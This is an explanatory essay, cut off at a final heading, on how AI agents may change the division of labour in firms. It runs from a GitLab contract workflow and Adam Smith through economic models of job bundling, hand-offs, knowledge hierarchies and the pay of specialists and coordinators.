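# How AI agents might reshape the division of labour in organisations over the next decade

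## What a function, a specialty and an AI agent are

The division of labour is how the work needed for one result is split among people, departments or machines. Companies and public bodies mostly split work by function. A function is a department or occupation that does one kind of work, such as finance, law, marketing or engineering. Professions divide their own field further into specialties, each with its own training, certification and claim to certain cases, as cardiology and radiology have within medicine. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human input between the steps. As they take over routine work inside functions and specialties, the old divisions could persist, blur or multiply over the next decade. The outcome depends a good deal on why people divided the work, and the reasons differ even within one ordinary piece of office work.

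### How a contract moves through a company

GitLab, a company that sells software to programmers, publishes much of its internal handbook, so an outsider can follow a customer contract through the company. A salesperson opens the customer's record and drafts a quote. If the customer wants something unusual, such as a price that rises each year, a team called the deal desk helps build the quote. Discounts and unusual payment terms go to the managers listed in the company's approval matrix. Under GitLab's *Sales Order Processing* rules, a discount that needs approval from finance or the chief revenue officer also needs a written case if the deal brings in $500,000 or more of recurring revenue a year.

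Other departments get involved depending on what the customer asks. Under GitLab's *Sales Guide*, security questions go to a security team and tax questions to a tax team. A screening tool compares the customer's details with lists of export restrictions, and when it finds a match, only the legal department may clear the account. If the customer wants different wording, someone in legal marks up the draft and the salesperson takes it to the customer and back. They repeat this until both sides accept. Legal then stamps the final version, but the stamp doesn't count as a signature, and nobody in sales may sign. During the negotiation, the salesperson also works with the customer success team to give the customer a smooth start, as GitLab's *Deal Closure* guidance recommends.

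Each of these moves is a hand-off, in which one worker passes unfinished work to another, who needs time to learn the context. GitLab reports that deals on the customer's contract form take 60 days longer to close, on average, than deals on GitLab's form with the customer's edits. Hand-offs may not explain the whole gap, because GitLab accepts customers' forms only for deals above $100,000, and big deals are probably slower anyway.

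Coordination means making separately done tasks fit together, and at GitLab it has become a job of its own. The company advertised for a *Deal Desk Analyst* to interpret what a deal is meant to do, advise on which approvals it needs and check unusual contracts against commercial, finance and legal policy.

Contracts also involve many people at organisations other than the software company GitLab. WorldCC, a body for contract managers, collected data from 756 organisations for its *Benchmark report 2023* (2023) and found that on average 29% of the workforce had some part in contracting. The definition is broad, including even people who only extract data from a signed contract, and the share varies widely between sectors. WorldCC also found that attempts to improve the process often run into disagreement over "who does what".

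Tax and export law take years to learn, which is reason enough for separate teams. The discount rules exist because salespeople, although they understand discounts, also want to close the deal.

### Practice, switching and the size of the market

Adam Smith gave the classic account of why skill leads to divided work in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He had seen a small workshop where ten men shared the steps of pin-making, of which there were about eighteen. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on. Together they made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith reckoned that an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty a day, and perhaps not one.

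Smith put the gain down to practice, to the time saved by not switching between tasks, and to the machines that people invent when they attend to one operation all day. The best evidence for practice is the comparison of nail-makers. A blacksmith who had never made nails could turn out two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and one who made them now and then eight hundred to a thousand. Boys who had done nothing else made more than 2,300. Each boy still blew the bellows, heated the iron and forged the whole nail, so the gap between boy and novice, at least sevenfold, owes nothing to cutting the job into steps. (Smith had the novice's figure on hearsay, but had watched the boys.)

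Smith illustrated the time lost in switching tasks with a weaver who also farms. The weaver loses time walking from his loom to his field, and more time sauntering before his mind settles on the new work. To show how specialisation leads to invention, Smith told of a boy whose whole job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine, so that the machine worked the valve and he was free to play.

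Smith applied the same reasoning to scholars, who had split into branches and become more expert in each, much as medical specialists did later. He also saw that farm work can't be divided as fully. Ploughing, sowing and reaping come at different seasons, so no one can do just one of them all year, and the same man often does all three. The seasons combine these tasks into a task bundle, which is the set of tasks that make up one job.

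The division of labour also needs enough customers. In *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, a later chapter of the same book, Smith observed that a porter can find steady work only in a large town. In the scattered villages of the Scottish Highlands, he wrote, every farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family. Similarly, a company that signs four foreign contracts a year cannot keep an export lawyer busy, so it relies on a generalist, a worker whose job spans tasks that usually belong to several functions or specialties.

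These causes can have opposite effects once a machine supplies some of the skill. If an agent gives a salesperson a sound first reading of a contract clause, years of practice matter less, and there is less reason to have a separate person read it. But if cheaper contract work leads companies to sign far more contracts, the larger market favours finer specialties. It is unclear from Smith's argument which effect is larger, and economists have since built formal models of the trade-off between specialisation and coordination.

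### The growth of functional departments

Departments such as marketing, which a workshop of ten pin-makers doesn't need, grew up with the large firms of the late nineteenth century. The best-known account of them is by the business historian Alfred Chandler. As Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin summarise it, new technology allowed firms in some industries to produce far more cheaply at large scale, but only if their plants ran constantly at close to capacity. A shortage of raw material or a build-up of unsold goods would wipe out the saving. So the firms took over their own supply and marketing, and built a hierarchy of managers to run the combined business. The meatpacker Swift had separate divisions for buying livestock, packing, shipping, sales, marketing and advertising, each under a manager who answered to headquarters.

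Chandler (1984), in *The Emergence of Managerial Capitalism*, compared the United States, Great Britain, Germany and Japan and found that large firms tended to follow a common pattern, though its pace and timing differed considerably between countries. How lasting the pattern is remains disputed. By the late twentieth century many firms were again using outside suppliers for work they had once done themselves. Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, therefore treats Chandler's firms as "a temporary episode" within the longer process that Smith described.

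If Langlois is right, departments are less durable than the specialised work inside them. When a firm hands its advertising to an agency, it loses its advertising department, but the copywriters keep writing copy, possibly for more clients and in narrower niches.

### Separation of duties

GitLab does not let salespeople sign contracts, however skilled they are or well they know the terms. The reason is a principle accountants call separation (or segregation) of duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, gives a standard statement of it in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), written for federal agencies. Managers should have different people authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle any assets involved, so that "no one individual controls all key aspects" of it.

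When an organisation pays a supplier, one clerk enters the invoice and someone else approves it. A clerk who could do both could invent a supplier and send the money to a private account. Banks apply the same rule, which they call maker and checker, and require at least two people for every transaction. Better training for the clerk would not remove the need for the second person, and might even make the clerk better at fraud.

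GAO accepts that the rule cannot fully prevent fraud, because two employees may collude, and that an office with very few staff may need a different control. The rule also creates daily hand-offs that add no expertise to the work.

A profession's jurisdiction is its recognised claim, by law or custom, to do a certain kind of work. This barrier can also remain after a gap in skill has closed. Where the law reserves a decision for a licensed doctor, a nurse with an excellent AI system may reach the same answer and still have no right to act on it.

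### What AI agents can do

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that take a general instruction, form a complex plan and carry it out on their own, even when that means doing business with others. They give two examples from OpenAI, both released in 2025: Operator, which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex, which does multi-step programming tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and at the end of 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. An agent might still be unable to take GitLab's contract from quote to signature, because much of that work is getting a decision from someone with the authority to make it.

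Agents also create work for people, above all verification, which is a person's check of what an AI produced before anyone uses it. A company could give that check to a second agent instead. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error, so it can be reasonable for a machine to check a payment, but it is risky for the same machine to prepare the payment as well. Hadfield and Koh point out that companies can copy one agent many times, and that the copies may make more closely correlated errors than different people would. If one copy enters an invoice and another approves it, the company appears to have two checks, but both may miss the same forged supplier.

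### Persist, blur and multiply

The three outcomes are harder to observe than to argue about, so each needs a definition that someone could test with data. All three definitions use a fixed list of tasks and the share of working time that people in each function spend on each task, before and after agents are introduced.

Divisions persist if people's tasks stay within the old boundaries, regardless of headcount. For example, the division around legal work persists if lawyers still do only the kinds of work they did before, even if agents now do half of it and the department has shrunk.

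Divisions blur if the tasks of different functions overlap more. One simple measure takes two functions, finds the smaller of their two time shares for each task, and adds these up:

overlap = Σ min(aₖ, bₖ)

Here aₖ and bₖ are the shares of time that the two functions spend on task k. The overlap is 0 when they share no tasks and 1 when they divide their time identically. Suppose a company's lawyers spend 90% of their time on contract wording and 10% on pricing, while its sales staff do the reverse. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If agents help the sales staff make simple wording changes, and their time on contract wording rises to 30%, the overlap rises to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

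Divisions multiply if the number of distinct specialties with their own training rises. A new job title counts as a specialty only if a body of people spend most of their time on the work and others must complete a course, certificate or apprenticeship to join them. Divisions can blur and multiply at the same time. For example, sales staff might take over simple contracts while a new specialty develops in auditing the agents that draft those contracts.

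A weakness of the overlap measure is that it depends on how the tasks are listed. Suppose lawyers and accountants both come to spend half their day checking agents' output. If the list has a single entry for "checking AI output", the two functions seem to have half merged. If it separates checking contracts from checking accounts, their overlap has hardly changed. The second list is better for most purposes, because a person who can check accounts cannot necessarily check a contract.

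### Persons, departments and machines

Specialisation can also change at one level without changing at another. A person is specialised if a few related tasks fill most of their working week. A department is specialised if it has its own head, its own budget and decisions that only it may take. A machine is more specialised the narrower the range of tasks it performs.

An organisation's departments and its workers' specialties can change independently. GitLab's legal department could keep its stamp, its manager and its sole right to clear export flags for another ten years while its lawyers become generalists. Lawyers who once dealt only with privacy or only with sales contracts might use agents to handle both, along with the export checks. A company may also abolish its marketing department and seat a copywriter, a designer and an analyst in each product team, where they do the same narrow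 work as before.

AI agents need not be divided along the same lines as functions or specialties. The tool that screens GitLab's customers for export restrictions does only that, though the legal team it serves does many kinds of work. Another company could use one general agent to support a staff of narrow specialists. An organisation chart would not show these arrangements, because it records departments. A study of how people spend their time could miss the closure of a department.

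## Economic models of where one job ends and the next begins

Smith held that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work. Becker and Murphy (1994, first published 1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that in modern economies the cost of coordinating specialists, which rises with their number, is usually the tighter limit. The breadth of a job then depends on the balance between the gain from specialising and the cost of coordinating. Economists who model AI and jobs still use this trade-off, and three models from 2026 show how AI could shift it.

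### How many specialists to combine

In Becker and Murphy's model, a team of n equally able workers makes one product. The product takes many tasks, all of them necessary, and each worker does an equal share, 1/n of the whole. Output per worker, written B, rises with n, because someone with fewer tasks practises each one more and has more reason to study it. The cost of coordination per worker, C, rises with n too. Net output per worker is

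y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where H stands for general knowledge. The best team size is the point at which one more member would add as much to C as to B.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10√n and C is n. A person working alone then nets 9, each member of a team of 25 nets 25, and each member of a team of 100 nets nothing. The best team size is 25. If coordination costs fell by half, the best size would be 100, and each worker would have a quarter as many tasks as before.

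Besides communication problems, Becker and Murphy's C includes shirking, which becomes more tempting as each worker's share of the proceeds shrinks, and hold-ups, in which one specialist exploits the others' dependence on their work. An AI agent that summarises a contract for its next reader would reduce misunderstandings. It would do less to resolve the conflict between the GitLab salesperson, who wants to close the deal, and the lawyer, who wants to protect the company, because they could read the same summary and still disagree.

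Becker and Murphy observed that most paediatricians treat all childhood diseases, though each would learn more by concentrating on one. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to see several specialists to get adequate care. Some paediatricians do specialise in liver disease or cancer, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

In the model, specialties also multiply as general knowledge grows, on the assumption that this knowledge makes specialised training more productive. Medicine fits this pattern. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% of American physicians by the time Becker and Murphy wrote. But they noted that American physicians were much more specialised than those in Canada and Western Europe. Doctors there had access to much the same medical knowledge, so something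 else must also have mattered, perhaps the way each country organises and pays for care.

AI need not act like general knowledge in this model. In the invented example, a gain of one fifth for everybody makes B equal to 12√n and raises the best team size from 25 to 36. Agents might instead mostly help the lone generalist, raising output from 10 to 34, while members of a team of 25 still produce 50 each. The curve B = 30 + 4√n fits both figures and lowers the best team size to four. The effect of AI on team size therefore depends largely on whether it helps specialists or generalists more.

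This model can't show which tasks each of the four should take on, because Becker and Murphy treat all tasks as equally difficult and equally connected. A model meant to locate the boundary between two jobs must include differences between tasks.

### Why an agent may get a step that a person does better

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe production as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps as an "AI chain", using each result in the next step, with a person checking only the final output.

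The worker repeats the attempt until it succeeds. If one check of the last output takes time t, and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected time for the whole chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵣ)

A longer chain succeeds less often, but it still needs only one check per attempt. A firm that gives a middle step to a person breaks the chain, and has to pay for that person's work and for a separate check of whatever AI did before it. That is why AI may end up with steps that people do better. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, with these times and success rates:

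| Step | Time by hand | Time per check of AI | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI, step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to a person and the last to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The chain works only about one time in four, so the worker checks nearly four outputs on average, but at 4 units per check that is still far quicker than doing the first step by hand, which takes 25. AI does the middle step only because it connects the first step to the last. Without the first step, a person should do the middle one, because a chain of the middle and last steps would take 14.8, against 10.4 with the middle step done by hand.

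The order of the steps matters for the same reason, even when the number of steps AI can do stays the same. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two good steps are adjacent, AI does both under one check and the total falls to about 24.

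These results depend heavily on Demirer and colleagues' assumption that a person can tell from the last output whether any earlier step went wrong, in the time it takes to check the last step alone. They point out that the argument still holds if each extra step adds a little checking time. It is weaker if the check misses errors, and a report based on the wrong table of data can still read well. The model also assumes that each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier attempts. The three-step example needs nearly four attempts on average, but an agent that misreads the same clause in the same way every time would gain nothing from trying again.

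If the model is roughly right, firms will reorganise in jumps. Demirer and colleagues rate AI quality on a scale where 1 means that AI never fails, and consider a workflow with one hard step and one easy step. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI. From 0.5 to about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easy step, and above that it chains the two steps. AI could therefore improve for several years with little effect on who does what before a small further improvement changes a lot. The researchers tested only chains within existing jobs, using records of AI use discussed later, because firms have had too little time to redraw the jobs themselves.

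### What a broad job costs

Over a longer period a firm can also decide which tasks make up each job. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, every task requires a certain amount of skill, which they measure by the wage it commands. A job's wage rate is the sum of the skills it needs, and the firm pays that rate for all the time the job takes:

cost of a job = (sum of its skills) × (sum of its times + the hand-off at its end)

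A broad job wastes skill. A professor who wipes the board earns a professor's wage for work that doesn't use their expertise. A firm would give every task to a separate worker if handing work over took no time or effort, but finding a cleaner mid-lecture and explaining what to do would take longer than wiping the board.

How hard it is to hand off work depends on the stage it has reached. A finished design or a signed-off specification is easy to pass on, but someone who takes over halfway through an analysis has to learn what the last person was thinking.

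Demirer and colleagues work through a case with three tasks. The first needs skill 3, takes 1 unit of time and takes another 3 to hand over. The second needs skill 1, takes 2 units and takes another 0.5 to hand over. The third needs skill 2 and takes 2 units, with no hand-off. A job's cost is the total skill it needs multiplied by its total time, including any hand-off at the end. Three separate jobs therefore cost 3 × 4 + 1 × 2.5 + 2 × 2 = 18.5. Joining the first two tasks lowers the cost to 4 × 3.5 + 4 = 18 because it avoids the long hand-off. Joining the last two instead costs 24, and combining all three costs 30.

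The later rows of this table apply the same cost formula as AI changes the first task in stages. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the first task | Three separate jobs | First two tasks joined | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 18 | Joined |
| Skill falls from 3 to 1 | 10.5 | 11 | Separate |
| Time falls from 1 to 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.4 | Joined |
| Hand-off falls from 3 to 2 | 8.7 | 9.4 | Separate |

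The same technology can narrow jobs or broaden them, and in this case it does each in turn. Multiplying out the two designs gives the condition for joining the first two tasks:

h₁ > t₂ + h₂ + (c₂ / c₁) × t₁

Here c is skill, t is time, h is the hand-off, and the numbers refer to the tasks. Combining the tasks into one job becomes more attractive if AI shortens either task, while splitting them becomes more attractive if it shortens the hand-off. Reducing the skill needed for the first task favours separate jobs, because a lower-paid worker now spends time on the hand-off. Reducing the skill needed for the second task favours a joint job, because the first worker can learn it at little extra cost.

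In a sales office, the first task might be drafting a contract and the second reviewing it. If agents make drafting easy, this condition favours keeping a separate, cheaper drafter. If they make reviewing easy, it favours having the drafter also review the contract, which makes the division between sales and legal work less clear.

The model allows a job to contain only neighbouring tasks, but real contracts don't move in a straight line. A GitLab draft, for example, goes back and forth between sales and legal. The model also leaves out the worker who is needed only four times a year, which was Smith's reason for generalists in small markets. Demirer and colleagues don't forecast whether jobs will get broader. They regard that as an empirical question, and their model as a list of what someone would have to measure to answer it.

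### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models how AI affects jobs that differ in how hard they are to split up. Each job in the model consists of two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one of them or do that task alone, leaving the other to a person. When separating the tasks costs little, the bundle is weak, so AI takes over one task and the human job narrows. When separating them is costly, the bundle is strong, and the worker keeps both tasks and uses AI to do one of them better. An AI system that is equally good at the task in both cases would therefore narrow one job but not the other.

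In *The task is not the job*, an essay for his newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano explains that a bundle of tasks can be strong because nobody knows in advance which ones a customer will need. A call about a small fault may turn out to involve a serious problem with the account, and whoever takes over has to learn the context. His co-author Wu spent time with a Chinese customer service company that had used its own specialised model for two years. The company still needed people to notice what customers weren't saying outright, and a senior manager there objected that separating this work from routine calls would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes".

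Spillovers between tasks also keep them bundled in one job. Someone who has interviewed a client usually understands the client's documents better, just as Garicano expects a radiologist to read a scan better after talking to the patient. Some tasks stay bundled because it is hard to tell afterwards who contributed what. If AI drafts an audit and an accountant signs it, banks and regulators will want a person to answer for the mistakes.

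These seem unlikely to all last equally well. An agent that hands over a call with a good summary makes switching easier, so unpredictable demand may hold fewer jobs together in ten years than it does now. Liability depends on courts and legislatures, so better software doesn't directly change it.

Whether AI raises or lowers employment in a weak bundle depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI halves the human work in each contract and the price falls by half. If customers then buy three times as many contracts, the firm needs 50% more workers. If they buy only one and a half times as many, it needs 25% fewer. In the model by Garicano and his co-authors, AI starts to replace labour in weak bundles once demand is inelastic enough, meaning that lower prices bring in few extra sales.

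The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, expects plenty of work in weak-bundle jobs until then. He argues that AI's strengths and weaknesses keep changing, so companies won't know which tasks to hire for and will hire generalists to fill the gaps. This is plausible, but it is his own addition to the two-task model, which describes one job that stays whole or gets narrower and has no outcome in which a worker picks up tasks from another function.

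Garicano argued in a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), that the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation. In his account, as coordination gets easier, AI takes one piece of a job after another until little of the job is left. Pay then falls, the journalist Peter Coy explains in *May Your Job Be Messy*, because once AI does the part that required real expertise, more people can do the rest.

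Travel agents, one of Garicano's examples, had a different experience. Online booking took over most of the searching and ticketing, and employment is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. Yet average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The remaining agents moved upmarket and charged for planning trips.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two. If automation removes the tasks that need the least expertise, the remaining job becomes more demanding, so pay rises and fewer people qualify, whereas if it removes the expert tasks, pay falls and more people can enter. Travel agents fit the first case, because booking a flight was the easy part of their job. The rise in their average earnings may still overstate individual agents' gains, since the average also goes up when the lowest-paid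 leave.

Garicano also compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% through 2034, and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%. He attributes the difference to the accountant's strong bundle, which includes interpreting tax law for a particular client and signing audits, and the clerk's weak one. But both figures are forecasts, and he had already seen them when he labelled the bundles. A proper test would grade a set of jobs as weak or strong before looking at employment. In his July talk he conceded that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

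### Lost context and the most expert task

Jobs can also change without AI taking over any task. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) ranks tasks by the expertise they need. Each job in the model pays the rate for its most expert task, so a firm that adds easy tasks to an expert's job pays the expert's rate for those too. If the firm gives the easy tasks to someone else, that person has to reconstruct the earlier work. The boundary between jobs settles where these two costs balance.

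Suppose a lawyer costs $100 an hour and a contract administrator $60, and a contract involves two tasks of an hour each. The lawyer can do both for $200. If the administrator takes the easier task but needs 50 minutes to understand the file, the two of them cost $210, so the lawyer should keep both. If an AI summary cuts the 50 minutes to 30, sharing the work costs $190, and the firm should split the job, even though people still do both tasks.

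In Gans's model, the effect of a machine taking over a task depends on what its operator needs to know. A machine with a standardised interface, which takes inputs and returns outputs in a set form, splits the job it enters. GitLab's export screening tool is close to this, since somebody who knows nothing else about the deal could run it. An agent that negotiates wording is harder for a stranger to operate, because it needs instructions from someone who knows what the customer has been told. When a machine requires this kind of context, the job of the person who has it tends to widen. Gans derives this widening for jobs in the middle of the expertise ranking, and only while the number of different jobs stays the same.

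One job can widen at another's expense. Gans uses the term "bundle protection" for one form of this, in which the most expert job survives and the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. A senior lawyer who directs a drafting agent might keep all the old duties and gain some, while the firm no longer employs the paralegal who wrote the drafts. Anyone who studied only the lawyers would miss the paralegal's lost job and conclude that strong bundles protect workers.

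Gans also finds that when technology improves smoothly, the content of jobs shifts much more than costs do. Near the cheapest arrangement the cost curve is almost flat, so moving a boundary between jobs slightly saves the firm very little. This may be one reason organisations keep old job descriptions long after they stop being ideal. Standardised interfaces and changes in the number of jobs bring larger, more sudden reorganisation.

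Costs are not the only consideration, because a worker with fewer tasks may do the remaining ones better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes joint work with the economist Avi Goldfarb in which automation frees time for the tasks that are left. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can take more care over strategy. If clients value that enough, the narrower job could be worth more than the old one.

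### Where the models disagree

All three 2026 modelling papers reject forecasting a job's future from the share of its tasks that AI can do. In their models, tasks stay in one job because separating them has some cost. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites all three and likewise treats job boundaries as a balance between the gains from dividing work more finely and the costs of separating work that must be combined again.

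The models differ most over pay, and the difference can reverse a prediction. Demirer and colleagues base a job's pay on the sum of its skills, while Gans bases it only on the most expert one. In the worked example, suppose AI has cut the first task's skill from 3 to 1 and changed nothing else. If pay depends on the sum, three separate jobs cost 10.5 and joining the first two tasks raises the cost to 11. If pay depends only on the most expert task in each job, the joined design costs 1 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 7.5, while separate jobs still cost 10.5.

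Actual wages probably lie somewhere between the two cases. Someone who already reads contracts well can learn another kind of contract with little training, while learning to read balance sheets takes much more. In section one's contract example, agents would then merge neighbouring legal specialties more readily than law and finance. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that skills overlap in practice. Their main results require only that each added task needs some new skill, but the exact point at which two jobs should merge depends on how much new skill each task adds.

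The two models also differ in whose time a hand-off takes up. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, it is the time of the worker who passes the work on, and in Gans's it is the recipient's. An AI tool that lets a lower-paid worker do the first task therefore reduces the cost of the hand-off in Demirer and colleagues' model but leaves it unchanged in Gans's.

The models leave separation of duties out of their cost calculations, so they probably overstate how readily firms will merge jobs that exist to check one another.

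### What would have to be measured

To apply the models to a real office, a researcher would need to know how long each step takes by hand, how long it takes to check the result when AI does it, and how often AI succeeds. They would also need to know how long a hand-off takes the sender and the receiver at each possible boundary between jobs. To predict pay and employment, they would also need to know how much more a worker earns for mastering one more task, and how much more customers buy when the price falls.

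Existing records contain little of this information. Payroll data include what people earn but very little about what they do each day. O*NET, the standard American database of occupations, lists roughly 18,000 tasks across more than 850 occupations but doesn't give the order in which people do them. Demirer and colleagues had to ask a language model for a likely order, and compared the results with processes that practitioners had documented.

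Gans therefore wants researchers to collect data on the time workers spend on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, the quality of the work that remains, and job advertisements for new specialist roles. These data would also correct a problem that Gans raised in the first version of his bundling paper. Studies of AI and wages usually assume that a job's tasks stay the same. If firms are changing which tasks belong to each job, these studies can report a gain where AI caused a loss, or the reverse.

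Time-use data would show that a boundary had moved but not why. To find out why, hand-off times would be the most useful thing to measure, and a small trial could do it. Researchers could give the same half-finished contract to people who have never seen it, give half of them an AI summary as well, and time how long each person takes before they can continue. The measurement would have to be fairly exact. In the worked example, once AI has cut the first task to skill 1 and time 0.2, the firm should join the first two tasks if the hand-off between them takes 2.8 units of time and separate them if it takes 2.6. But the two arrangements cost nearly the same in that range, so a firm that chose wrongly would lose only about 1%.

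## What models of whole firms predict for specialists and coordinators

In the models of job boundaries, a firm divides one process into jobs as cheaply as possible. Firms also have to decide who helps whom and how many people to employ, which affects what specialists and coordinators earn. The standard model of who helps whom is the knowledge hierarchy, which Luis Garicano introduced in 2000.

### Routine problems and exceptions

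In a knowledge hierarchy, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to someone who knows more. A customer service worker, for example, resets passwords but sends a disputed charge to a supervisor. This leaves the most knowledgeable people free for hard cases. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, start from a simple version of the model. Everyone has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. Each worker takes on one project, which succeeds if someone solves its problem. A worker who gets stuck asks a "solver", and every request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The number of workers that one solver can support is therefore

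n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Suppose h is 1/2 and each worker can solve 60% of problems. One solver can then support five workers. If the solver can solve 90% of problems, the six people complete 4.5 projects on average, compared with 3.9 if they all work alone. If better communication cut h to 1/4, the solver could support ten workers. In this model, better communication always moves people from specialised problem-solving into routine work, because the best solvers can serve more people.

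In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg reviewed the early evidence and concluded that it had so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications. That research predates AI agents, which can take either role in the hierarchy.

### AI as a co-worker or only an adviser

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to the model and give them all the same level of knowledge. An autonomous agent can carry out projects, as a worker does, or help others, as a solver does. A non-autonomous agent can only give advice, either because the technology is limited or because regulators forbid it from doing more.

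The effect of autonomous agents depends on how much they know. If they know about as much as an ordinary worker, they take over routine work and people move into problem-solving. The best solvers switch to supporting AI agents, so the remaining human workers get help from people who know less than their old solvers did. If the agents know as much as a solver, the least knowledgeable human solvers move into routine work.

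Ide and Talamàs illustrate a case where h is 1/2 and there are equally many people at every level of knowledge. About 24% of people are solvers before AI arrives. Autonomous agents with knowledge of 0.425 raise that share to about 47%, while agents with knowledge of 0.85 reduce it to at most 15%, because nobody who knows less than the AI remains a solver. A profession could therefore gain expert jobs for several years and then lose them as the technology improved.

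In this case, the model's equations give the following pay for the people at the two ends of the scale, where a completed project is worth 1.

| AI agents | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous, knowledge 0.425 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous, knowledge 0.85 | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advice only, knowledge 0.425 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice only, knowledge 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

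In these models, autonomous agents benefit the person at the top, who can direct a team of them cheaply. They help the person at the bottom only if the agents know enough to give useful advice, because they also compete for routine work. Someone who knows exactly as much as an autonomous agent is always worse off. Agents that can only advise are best for the person at the bottom, but total output is lower because some computing capacity goes unused.

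In several experiments, AI helped the weakest workers most. Ide and Talamàs point out that those experiments tested assistants, so the finding may not hold for agents that do the work themselves.

The model assumes that there are more projects than people and agents together can take on, so nobody is unemployed. In an extension where computing capacity exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The model also ranks people only by how much they know, not by what they know about, so it can describe a junior lawyer taking on a senior lawyer's cases but not a lawyer taking on accounting work.

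### Six coders, six writers and two coordinators

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, allows for different kinds of skill. Its main example has fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both, but they are better at helping others work together, with a coordination score of 0.97 compared with 0.75 for everyone else.

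A firm's competence depends on its members' average scores at coding and writing. Imas and colleagues combine the two averages with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, and so does a firm of six coders. A firm of three coders and three writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI system that scored 3 at both skills would beat each of the fourteen people working alone, but a thousand copies of it would still average 3 at each skill. If both firms had the same coordination score, a firm of copies would produce less per member than the mixed human team.

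Output per member also depends on the firm's size, m, and its average coordination score, k:

output per member = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the loss from coordinating with more people, as long as k is below 1. Output per member is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − k) − 1 members. That is six for a team of coders and writers, and a coordinator raises it to seven. Two firms of seven together produce 182 units, compared with 165 for two firms of six without coordinators. Before AI arrives, a coordinator earns 2.41 despite being the worst in the economy at both tasks.

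Firms can then rent AI copies for 1 each. They sell into a very large market, where buyers will take any amount at a fixed price, and a niche market, where demand runs out. Pay changes as follows:

| AI | Coder or writer | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Matches the average person working alone, at tasks and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordination than before | 0.39 | 0.48 |

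With average AI, all fourteen people keep their jobs, and mixed human teams still produce more per member than firms made up only of AI copies. But pay falls, because the AI firms sell the same product and push down its price.

Once AI is better than everyone at coding and writing, the coordinators work with AI in the large market and the specialists form balanced teams in the niche one. The coordinators now earn more than the specialists, but only because their pay has fallen less, by 80% rather than 91%. In this scenario, specialists would earn more by moving into management than by staying in specialist work, but still less than they earned before.

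### When AI coordinates better than people

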